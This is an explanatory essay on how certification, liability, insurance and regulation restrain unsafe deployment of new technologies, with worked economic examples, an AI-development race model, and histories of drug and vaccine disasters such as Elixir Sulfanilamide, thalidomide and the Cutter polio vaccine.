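# Unsafe commercial deployment of new technologies, and how certification and liability restrain it

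## How recklessness shifts costs to others, and how certification and liability respond

Unsafe commercial deployment is the sale or use of a new technology before anyone has shown that it is safe. Disputes about it have arisen over medicines, nuclear power stations, airliners, a deep-sea submersible, driverless cars and frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that deploys the technology keeps the profit if things go well. If they go badly, part of the harm may fall on third parties, people who did not make, buy or use the product. A pedestrian hit by a test car and a family living downwind of a reactor are both third parties.

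Economists use the term "externality" for a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it and profit from it. Externalities can arise without wrongdoing, since even a careful driver puts pedestrians at some risk. Recklessness means going ahead while aware of a serious risk and without good reason to take it. A firm is probably reckless if its engineers have reported a defect and it ships the product anyway to meet a deadline. If the firm honestly did not know about the defect, it may have been careless, but it was not reckless.

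The people at risk could in principle bargain with the firm and pay it to be more careful, but they are usually too many and too scattered, they cannot tell in advance which of them an accident will hurt, and they often do not know that the risk exists. The law therefore intervenes, mainly by demanding evidence of safety before harm occurs, through certification, or by making the firm pay afterwards, through liability.

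### Forms of certification

Certification is a formal finding by someone with recognised authority that a product meets a stated safety standard. Its strictest form is approval before sale, which bars a firm from selling a product until a public authority has accepted evidence about it. Under delegated certification, the authority remains formally in charge but lets the maker's staff make some of the safety findings. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and authorities check afterwards, if at all.

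The looser forms are attractive because a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any outside inspector, and the authority does not have to pay them. But their employer profits from a favourable finding. Every form also depends on the quality of the standard, and a new technology often reaches the market before anyone has written a good one.

Certification matters more to bystanders than to customers. Customers who distrust an uncertified product can decline to buy it, which puts some pressure on the maker, but bystanders cannot protect themselves this way. A label that only informs buyers does little for bystanders unless buyers care about other people's safety, so bystanders depend on rules that keep unsafe products out of use.

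### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Steven Shavell, the Harvard economist who developed much of the theory of accident liability, distinguishes two basic liability rules in his dictionary article *liability for accidents* (2008). Under negligence, defendants are liable for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they are liable regardless of the care they took. Negligence is the usual rule; courts and legislatures reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

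A negligence rule needs a test of what care is reasonable. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a dispute over a sunken barge that the American judge Learned Hand (1947) decided for a federal appeals court. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a crowded Manhattan pier, loaded with flour. A tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted her mooring lines and then cast off a line that joined her group of barges to the next one. The lines to the pier gave way, six barges drifted off together, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her attendant had left twenty-one hours before she broke loose.

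The barge's owner wanted compensation, so the court had to decide whether the owner had itself been careless in leaving her unattended. Hand made the answer depend on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precaution is liable when

B < P × L

that is, when the care would have cost less than the harm it was meant to prevent, weighted by the chance of that harm. Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that a storm or a busy harbour raises the danger, and on the other side that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", since attendants have to go ashore at times. He concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours in daylight. The owner therefore recovered only two thirds of the loss that came from the sinking.

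Economists state the test slightly differently, because a precaution seldom eliminates a risk. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the resulting probability of an accident, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar, or −p′(x)h = 1. Economists therefore compare the cost of a precaution with the *reduction* in expected harm it produces.

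If courts set the standard correctly and defendants can pay, both rules lead firms to this level of care. Under strict liability the firm pays for all the harm and so weighs it against the cost of prevention. Under negligence it takes due care because it then owes nothing. But Shavell points out that the rules differ in how much of the activity firms undertake. A careful firm under negligence pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has too little reason to do less of a dangerous activity or to stay out of the business. The same weakness affects any conduct that courts find hard to judge, and he gives research and development as an example. A court applying strict liability has to measure only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also determine what the defendant did and what it should have done. If courts make mistakes about this, some firms will take excessive care to avoid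 being wrongly found negligent.

Courts sometimes add punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. There is an economic case for them where injurers often go undetected. If an injurer causes harm h and victims succeed in holding it liable with probability q, a total award of h/q restores the expected payment to h. For example, if victims can trace a firm's pollution one time in four, the firm would pay four times the harm each time they do. Under strict liability, if injurers are always held liable, payments above the harm tend to make them too cautious.

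### When the firm cannot pay

The threat of a lawsuit deters a firm too little if the firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Such a firm is called judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person who owns $30,000 and could cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it could cost only $30,000. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear power plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, only because it cannot lose more than it has.

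A larger example shows how much the two calculations can differ. A firm with $1 billion in assets can gain $100 million by releasing a product that has a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of harm. Liability is strict, the victims are certain to sue and win, and the firm cares only about its average financial result. A court could take no more than the firm's $1 billion.

Society's expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. The firm's is at most 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. The firm therefore releases the product, which in expectation leaves it $90 million ahead and society as a whole $400 million worse off.

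Suppose that a $50 million precaution would halve the risk. It would save society $250 million in expected harm but save the firm only $5 million, so the firm does not buy it. Omitting the precaution is plainly negligent under the Hand formula, but a court would find negligence only after the disaster, when victims could still recover only the same $1 billion. Even with the precaution, society's expected harm and costs would total $300 million, against a gain of $100 million, so it would be better not to release the product at all.

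Under strict liability, the precaution pays for itself only if half a per cent of the firm's assets exceeds $50 million, which means assets above $10 billion. Above that level the release is also unprofitable, so the firm stays out. Under a negligence rule, the firm would buy the precaution once its assets exceeded $5 billion, because doing so removes the whole 1% risk to its assets rather than half of it. Shavell proves the general result that negligence keeps firms careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. But under negligence the firm goes ahead with the release however rich it is. Once it has taken the precaution it is not liable for any harm, so it keeps a $50 million profit while others bear the remaining $250 million of expected harm.

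Larger awards do not help when a firm already owes more than it owns. If a court triples a $50 billion judgment against a firm worth $1 billion, it still collects only $1 billion. This is one reason some proposals would award punitive damages after near misses, while the firm can still pay. A legal cap on liability, such as the one that protects nuclear operators in some countries, has much the same effect on a wealthy firm as a lack of assets has on a poor one.

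### What compulsory insurance changes

The firm in the example would never choose to insure itself fully, since most of the premium would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims, but the law can require it to buy insurance. Suppose the firm must carry $20 billion of liability insurance, and the insurer charges only the expected loss. The premium is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, which exceeds the $100 million gain from the release. The firm's own assets would also remain at risk, because $30 billion of the harm would still be uncovered. The release would therefore lose money, and the firm would drop it.

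| Expected result, in $ million | Society | Firm, no insurance | Firm, $20 billion cover, insurer can check the precaution | Firm, $20 billion cover, insurer cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the precaution | −400 | +90 | −110 | −110 |
| Release with the precaution | −200 | +45 | −55 | −155 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The table ignores the small effect of the premium on the assets left for a court to take.)

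Insurance here replaces a rare bill, which the firm could never pay, with a certain premium that it can. A tax equal to the expected harm would do the same. The effect on care depends on whether the insurer can verify the precaution. If it can, it will halve the premium for a firm that takes the precaution, and spending $50 million then saves the firm $105 million. If it cannot, the premium stays the same and the precaution again saves the firm only $5 million.

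Full insurance without inspection is even worse, because the firm has nothing of its own at stake. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that the law requires to hold a $1 billion policy. Without insurance, the utility might have trained its operators well and inspected the plant often for fear of losing its $200 million. If it is covered by an insurer that cannot judge the training, it may do neither. Insurers can check safety equipment fairly easily, but it is much harder for them to check how a workforce behaves each day.

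The $20 billion policy also leaves part of the externality in place. With the precaution taken and verified, releasing the product costs the firm $155 million but costs society $300 million. A firm would still sell a similar product that earned $200 million, at an expected net loss to society of $100 million. Insuring the full $50 billion would close the gap between the firm's cost and society's. The example also assumes that the insurer knows the risk is 1%. A new technology may have no record of losses from which to estimate the risk, and if the insurer thinks it is 0.1%, the premium falls to $20 million and the firm releases the product.

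Other remedies have their own weaknesses. Allowing only firms with large assets to carry on a dangerous activity ensures that those firms have something to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, accepts that such rules can improve decisions but warns that they may shut out poorer firms whose activity would have been worthwhile. His earlier paper describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who would gladly have paid that $100,000. Courts can also extend liability to a parent company or to others who control the firm, which helps if those parties have money and can influence what the firm does. Criminal penalties reach managers whose company has nothing left to lose, although prison is costly to society.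 Finally, an authority can order the precaution directly.

### Lawsuits or advance regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) examines whether to rely on lawsuits or on safety rules set in advance. Shavell identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) presents a companion model that applies these considerations to everyday and large-scale risks.

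The person responsible for a risk often knows more about it than a public authority does, which is a reason to rely on liability. A homeowner can look at a particular tree to find out how likely it is to fall on the neighbour's garage, but no public authority can know this. Some risks, though, require medical or ecological expertise that an authority is more likely to have. With a new technology, the developer knows how the product works and what its own tests revealed, but a regulator who sees several firms' results may know more about how such products generally fail.

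The case for regulation is stronger where the possible harm is very large, because the injurer may be unable to pay for all of it. Shavell's examples are nuclear accidents, widespread exposure to asbestos and the mass use of drugs with harmful side effects. The injurer may also escape a suit in such cases. The cause of an illness can be hard to establish, since lung cancer, for example, may come from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. The illness may appear decades after the exposure, or the harm may be spread so thinly across many people that none of them finds it worth suing.

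Liability generally costs less to administer than inspection, because courts act only when harm has occurred, whereas inspectors must visit safe and unsafe firms alike. Shavell (2012) shows this advantage in a formal model of the negligence rule. Lawsuits are still expensive. Shavell's 2008 survey cites estimates that the parties and the courts spend a dollar or more on the process for every dollar a victim receives.

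These considerations conflict for rare catastrophes. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter in a 1994 volume from the US National Academy of Engineering, recommends regulation where firms are too poor to pay for the harm they cause, and lawsuits for events of very low probability, because writing and enforcing rules is slow and expensive. A 1% chance of $50 billion in harm fits both descriptions. In that example, at least, the size of the harm favors regulation. The precaution is worth $200 million to society after its own cost, so an authority could spend a great deal on enforcing it and still leave society better off. Lawsuits cost nothing unless the disaster happens, but that saving is not worthwhile if they fail to prevent it.

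The 1983 model also explains why using both instruments is often best. The regulator knows how dangerous firms are on average but cannot tell them apart, so it sets one standard for all. That standard is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Each firm knows its own danger but discounts the threat of a lawsuit because it might not be sued or might not be able to pay. When both instruments are used, the standard sets a minimum, and liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. The regulator can then set the minimum lower than it would without liability, which spares the safest firms some needless expense.

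In Shavell's numerical example, firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms also face liability, with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70, and all but the least dangerous firms take more care than it requires. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of a suit, the best standard is $76. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, it returns to $86.12, because the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing to regulation.

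The firm with $1 billion in assets that could cause $50 billion of harm is far into that last region. For such a risk, the usual recommendation to combine regulation and liability holds only if something, such as compulsory insurance, first restores the firm's stake in the outcome. Regulation without liability is also flawed, because a firm that complies does not pay for the harm that remains, and so has too little reason to ask whether it should be in the business at all.

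The model assumes that the regulator knows the average danger accurately and that firms obey the standard. In an extension, the regulator knows of a danger that firms underestimate, so more of the restraint has to come from regulation. The model does not cover dangers that both misjudge, which are common with new products. Shavell leaves out administrative costs, and he cautions that his theory fits actual law only approximately because pressure from interest groups also shapes the rules that countries adopt.

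### Why one firm can set the risk for everyone

When several firms could release the same dangerous product, the danger to the public depends on the least cautious of them. If four firms hold back and a fifth releases the product, the public still faces the risk.

New technologies can harm others even if nobody is reckless. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of agents who want only the common good, each of whom can take a step that would affect all the others. If each acts on its own judgment of whether the step is wise, the step will be taken more often than it should be, because judgments vary and the agent who acts will tend to be the one who has most underestimated the harm.

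Suppose that a product is unsafe, and that each of five firms has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the product is 41%. With ten firms, it is 65%. The public therefore faces four or six times the error rate of a single firm, even though no firm has become less careful.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much because everyone else valued the item at less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding lower. Bostrom and colleagues propose a similar remedy, a principle of conformity that would discourage an agent from acting alone on its own assessment. If release required three of the five firms to judge the product safe, the chance of a wrongful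 release would fall from 41% to less than 1%.

The 41% figure assumes that the firms' errors are independent. If all five firms rely on the same flawed test, they will mostly be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one errs falls back towards 10%, but their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right. The model also applies less when a firm can withdraw a product before it has done much damage, or when the harm falls only on the firm that made the mistake. Finally, the model assumes good intentions, whereas a firm that expects to lose $10 million where society loses $500 million could go ahead without misjudging anything.

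*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, rejects the practical lesson and objects that people cite the curse mainly when they want to stop someone else from acting. If the majority is wrongly timid, a single dissenter may be the only one who will do something useful, and a norm of conformity would hold that person back too. The case for conformity is therefore strongest where a mistaken release would be very harmful and hard to undo, and fairly weak for ordinary products that a seller can recall.

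Competition adds a motive to be careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team assumes that finishing first matters enormously, and each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

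A simplified race between two teams illustrates the mechanism. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus s, and the faster team wins. The winner's system is safe with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team values a safe victory by either side equally, and at e = 1, it considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

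Suppose the leading team is ahead in capability by d, and both teams know it. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − d. Winning that way is worth just under s − d to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is therefore d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

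Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, because the gap between the leader and the next team tends to shrink. In the full model of *Racing to the precipice*, additional teams and additional enmity can both increase the danger, especially if the outcome depends more on risk-taking than on skill. More surprisingly, information also increases the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a specific reason to cut corners that an uninformed team lacks.

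These conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions that the winner takes the whole prize and that safety work always slows a team down. In many markets, a firm that arrives second with a better product does well, and in some of them, safety work also makes the product more reliable and easier to sell. The race also has no liability or certification. An enforceable standard that applied to every team would keep the follower from overtaking by being less safe, so the leader could be careful without losing. A standard that bound only some teams would slow down those that obeyed it and might allow a team that did not to win.

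When a reckless firm causes an accident, its careful competitors also suffer. Suppose that five firms each expect $2 billion in future profits from a new market, and that one serious accident would frighten customers or governments into closing it. A firm that runs a 1% risk of such an accident puts $20 million of its own expected profits at stake and $80 million of its rivals'. That $80 million is a further externality, within the industry. Sharing the risk also weakens each firm's reward for being careful. If all five firms run a 1% risk, the chance that the market closes is 4.9%; if one of them halves its own risk, the chance falls only to 4.4%. This assumes that customers and officials cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one. If they can, an accident may send the careless firm's customers to its rivals, which rewards caution. Credible certification can help them tell the difference,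 so established firms sometimes have a commercial interest in strict common standards. They may also have an interest in standards that new competitors cannot afford to meet.

### The cost of delay

Strict rules delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, and people can die waiting for a useful product. Suppose that a new medicine would save 1,000 lives a year and that an authority takes two years to review it. The delay leads to 2,000 deaths. Suppose also that the medicine might have a hidden defect that would kill 50,000 people. If the review is certain to find the defect, it saves more lives than are lost to the delay only when the chance of the defect is above 4%. If the review would find the defect only half the time, the chance has to be above 8%.

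Officials may be inclined to wait too long, because the harm from delaying a good product is less visible than the harm from approving a bad one. People injured by an approved product can be identified, and they can hire lawyers and blame whoever approved it. People who die because a product arrived too late usually never learn that it could have saved them, and neither do their families. The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If five reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe product dangerous, and any one of them can veto it, the chance that they block it is again 41%.

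Liability can be too heavy when a firm does not capture all the benefits of a release. In the worked example, the $100 million was the whole benefit. If customers also gained $600 million beyond what they paid, the release would be worth $200 million to society after the expected harm, but a firm that had to bear the full $500 million would not go ahead. The firm could recover part of its customers' benefit by charging more. It could not charge for knowledge that other companies would pick up from its work, so some people argue for lighter rules on new technologies than on established ones.

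That argument concerns total gains and losses, but third parties have reason to care about how these are distributed. A release that benefits customers by $600 million and exposes other people to $500 million of expected harm makes society richer on average, but the people bearing the risk get none of the gain, and little compensation if the firm is judgment-proof. Insurance that actually pays them solves part of this problem, but it does nothing for people who die in the accident.

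How much delay is worth accepting depends on what testing can reveal in that time. When a harm is frequent and visible, a small, closely supervised early release may reveal more than years of paperwork, at little risk to anyone. This approach is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. A product with a 1% chance of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without one, so ten years without a disaster is only weak evidence that the product is safe.

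## Medicines: from no testing to approval before sale

In a few decades, American medicines went from almost no safety testing to approval before sale, mainly because of two disasters. Bad medicines mostly harm their users, who can protect themselves little better than bystanders can, because a patient cannot judge a drug by looking at it and usually takes it on a doctor's advice. Some victims are third parties, such as a child in the womb or a relative who catches a disease from someone who received a contaminated vaccine.

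### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide, an early treatment for streptococcal infections, was already sold as tablets and powder. In 1937, after a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid, the firm's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The firm sent out 633 shipments.

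Diethylene glycol causes kidney failure. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. A few animal experiments would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported it. Massengill was probably negligent rather than reckless, since nothing suggests that its chemists knew the solvent was toxic. Its conduct after the first deaths is harder to excuse, because it asked more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product without telling them it could kill, and sent a stronger warning only when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted.

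The federal drug law of 1906 prohibited adulterated and mislabelled medicines but did not require safety tests. The FDA could seize Massengill's elixir only because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none. If the label had read "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act. It assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered all of the 240 gallons made except about six, which caused all the deaths.

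The owner, Samuel Massengill, denied any responsibility for the deaths but pleaded guilty in two criminal cases. The fine was $16,800 in the first case, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, and $9,300 in the second, according to another of the library's records. The fines totaled $26,100, or about $250 per death.

Private claims cost the firm more. In December 1937 Time magazine put the firm's assets at $300,000 and its largest settlement so far at $2,000. Time reported that families had collected more than $150,000 by the following October, and EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* puts the eventual total above half a million. Even so, the firm was close to judgment-proof, since awards of $10,000 for each of 100 deaths would have come to more than three times its reported assets.

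Reformers had sought a stronger drug law for years, and the deaths ended the deadlock in Congress. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a manufacturer to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within sixty days, the drug could go on sale.

### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. West Germans could buy it over the counter (*The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*). Distributors sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe (Vargesson 2015, *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*). Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, sometimes from free sample packets.

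The drug damages an embryo if the mother takes it between about the 20th and 36th day after fertilisation, when she may not yet know she is pregnant. More than 10,000 children, about half of them West German, were born with shortened or missing limbs or with damage to the eyes, ears, heart and other organs. Up to 40% of the severely affected babies died in infancy. In 1961 the doctors Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently identified the cause, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug that November.

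The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill, in the United States in September 1960. Supervisors at the FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier, because they expected it to be an easy review. In an oral history interview for the FDA, she recalled that many of the doctors' reports in the application were "more testimonials than scientific studies". She therefore asked for better clinical trials. The chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed the file with her also found gaps.

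Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for long periods. She asked Merrell for more information and then for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She reasoned that if a few months of use could injure an adult's nerves, up to nine months of exposure might harm a child. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It declined to run another study and offered a label warning instead.

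Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she could refuse the application because the 1938 Act required the manufacturer to prove that a drug was safe, and Merrell had not done so. The drug would have gone on the market if she had missed the sixty-day deadline. Each time she declared the application incomplete, however, Merrell had to submit more evidence and she gained another sixty days. The company kept pressing her, partly because it wanted to have the drug on sale for the Christmas season, when sedatives sold best. It withdrew the application in March 1962.

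Kelsey's refusal prevented sales, but the law barely regulated trials. Merrell had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. More than 1,200 doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. The company told some of these doctors that approval was near and that they need not worry much about keeping records. The FDA acknowledged 17 affected births. Kelsey traced ten cases to the American trials and at least seven to tablets from overseas. Both the FDA's count and Kelsey's are probably too low. NPR's *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits* (2026) cites an estimate of around a hundred survivors, who are asking Congress for recognition and $150,000 each.

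Compensation elsewhere was slow, and most of it came from negotiation rather than court judgments. In December 1970 a German court abandoned the criminal trial of Grünenthal's owner and eight executives, according to the German broadcaster DW. The company had agreed that year to pay 100 million marks if the families gave up their claims. That settlement never took effect, according to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in *§ 15(2) second sentence of the Contergan Foundation Act* (2024). Instead, a 1972 law extinguished the German victims' claims against the company and created a public foundation, to which Grünenthal and the state each contributed 100 million marks. Since 1997 taxpayers have paid the whole cost of the pensions. The maximum pension rose more than sixfold in 2013, to €6,912 a month. Much of the cost of the injuries thus moved from the children to the public, while the company's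 share stayed fixed.

Distillers, which distributed thalidomide in Britain, agreed in 1973 to pay more than £20 million for over 400 children after an eleven-year legal battle. Each child got about 40% of what they might have won in a separate suit, according to the Macau Daily Times' *Final deal for thalidomide victims*. The ABA Journal's *Thalidomide plaintiffs agree to $80M settlement in Australian case* describes a settlement of roughly $80 million for more than 100 Australian claimants, who had waited about half a century. Grünenthal first apologised explicitly in 2012, without admitting liability.

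The US Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. These required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works, ended automatic approval, and gave the FDA much more control over human trials. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so the effectiveness rule did not address what had gone wrong. The rule came from an earlier bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, which the disaster revived. But a regulator needs to know a drug's benefits to decide which risks are acceptable. Doctors now use thalidomide, with strict precautions against pregnancy, to treat the blood cancer multiple myeloma and complications of leprosy.

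### How approval works today

The manufacturer, not the FDA, tests a new drug, starting in the laboratory and usually in animals, to look for toxic effects and find a safe starting dose. Tests in a single species can be unreliable. Mice, for example, are much less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys are.

Before giving the drug to people, the company files an investigational new drug application with its results, its manufacturing methods and a plan for the first trial. The FDA has thirty days to stop the trial. An ethics committee must also approve it, and participants must normally give informed consent. Human testing then usually has three phases, for which the FDA gives these typical figures:

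| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Safety and dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | First evidence of benefit, side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Proof of benefit, less common side effects | 25–30% |

At these rates, about 6% of drugs would pass all three phases. In the larger trials, researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, so a difference in outcome is probably due to the drug.

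The company then submits a new drug application with its data and proposed label. FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists examine the evidence and may reanalyse it, while inspectors can visit factories and trial sites. The agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application for review, or six months for a priority drug. It can approve the drug, sometimes with conditions, or explain why it will not. The company supplies the evidence but the FDA judges it, so this is not self-certification.

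Trials cannot detect every danger. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one case among 3,000 trial patients is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. If the drug were approved and a million people took it, about 100 would suffer liver failure. Manufacturers must therefore report serious side effects after approval, and the FDA can require further studies, new warnings or restrictions on use. It can also withdraw approval.

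Approving a formula does not guarantee what is in each bottle, so someone still has to inspect factories and test ingredients. In 2022, diethylene glycol and a related chemical contaminated cough syrups in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia, and more than 300 children died, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*.

### Whether approval delays good drugs

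Economists soon asked whether the 1962 amendments kept out more good drugs than bad ones. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman used the relationship between market size and drug introductions before 1962 to predict how many drugs with new active ingredients would have been introduced without the amendments. His model predicted about 41 a year, while the actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16.

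The missing drugs might have been useless, so Peltzman also looked at sales. He reasoned that doctors and patients gradually abandon drugs that do not work. If the amendments were screening out such drugs, new drugs should have held their sales better than earlier ones. He found little sign of this, and estimated that consumers' net loss was comparable to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

The first step attributes any fall in innovation after 1962 to the law, even if something else caused it. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, where rules were looser in the 1960s. New drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had other causes, but Grabowski and his colleagues still concluded that regulation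 had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug.

Peltzman's sales test is reliable only if doctors can tell which drugs work, and a review of older medicines casts doubt on that. After 1962 the FDA had expert panels examine drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Of some 3,400 products, the agency eventually found that about 1,050 lacked evidence of effectiveness, although doctors had been prescribing many of them for years. Peltzman therefore probably underestimated how much the amendments protected patients from ineffective drugs.

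William Wardell, an American pharmacologist, compared drug introductions in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found 77 drugs available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. He later estimated that practolol, a British heart drug, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to cause serious eye damage and abdominal scarring, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Estimates of lives lost to delayed approval often assume that a drug is as safe as it seemed at the time.

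More recent work examines a 1992 law under which companies pay fees that fund faster reviews. Philipson and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. These figures support faster review, but companies still had to complete the trials during that period, so the figures provide little evidence about abolishing trials. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, reported more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before its new deadlines, but the agency disputed their data.

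The American lag behind Europe has since largely disappeared. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) found that the FDA took a median of 322 days to review drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, compared with 366 days at the European agency. The remaining delay is mostly the years spent on trials, and how much of it is worthwhile depends on the disease. Patients with a fatal illness and no treatment have more reason to accept weak evidence than patients who already have a good drug. The FDA has partly recognised this since 1992 by allowing accelerated approval of drugs for serious conditions, based on early indicators such as tumour shrinkage, with further trials to follow.

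### The Cutter vaccine and liability without negligence

In April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which manufacturers made by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California still contained live virus and gave children polio. Time's *Medicine* column reported eleven deaths, and polio in 125 third parties, mostly relatives, who had been in close contact with people who received the vaccine. Government certification failed because it relied on poor safety tests, which officials promptly tightened.

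Anne Gottsdanker and Randall Phipps, two children with paralysed limbs, joined their parents in suing Cutter. The virologist Wendell Stanley testified that the testing methods of 1955 were "grossly inadequate" in the light of later knowledge. The jurors voted 10 to 2 that Cutter had not been negligent, but 11 to 1 to hold it liable for breach of implied warranty, the unstated legal promise that goods are fit for their purpose. They thought this rule "extremely harsh" but awarded the families $147,300.

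Cutter appealed, arguing that it had sold nothing to the children, since their doctors had bought the vaccine from pharmacies. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960). California already allowed people to sue the maker of bad food that someone else had bought, and the judges saw no reason to treat a vaccine differently. Cutter also argued that strict liability would slow the development of new medicines. The court replied that this might excuse a vaccine that failed to protect, but hardly one that caused the disease it should have prevented. In a later vaccine case, the Court of Appeal dropped the language of warranty and applied strict liability directly.

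Other courts extended manufacturers' duties to vaccines with no manufacturing defect. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man had developed polio after taking an oral vaccine, which contains weakened live virus and has a roughly one-in-a-million risk of causing the disease. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the manufacturer must make sure recipients are warned at mass vaccination clinics, where no doctor weighs the risk for each patient.

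By the 1980s most of the litigation concerned the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which parents blamed for brain damage. Families filed nine suits in total against its manufacturers from 1978 to 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine (*Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, US Supreme Court, 2011). Later research attributed many of the supposed injuries to genetic epilepsy, so the vaccine had probably not caused them.

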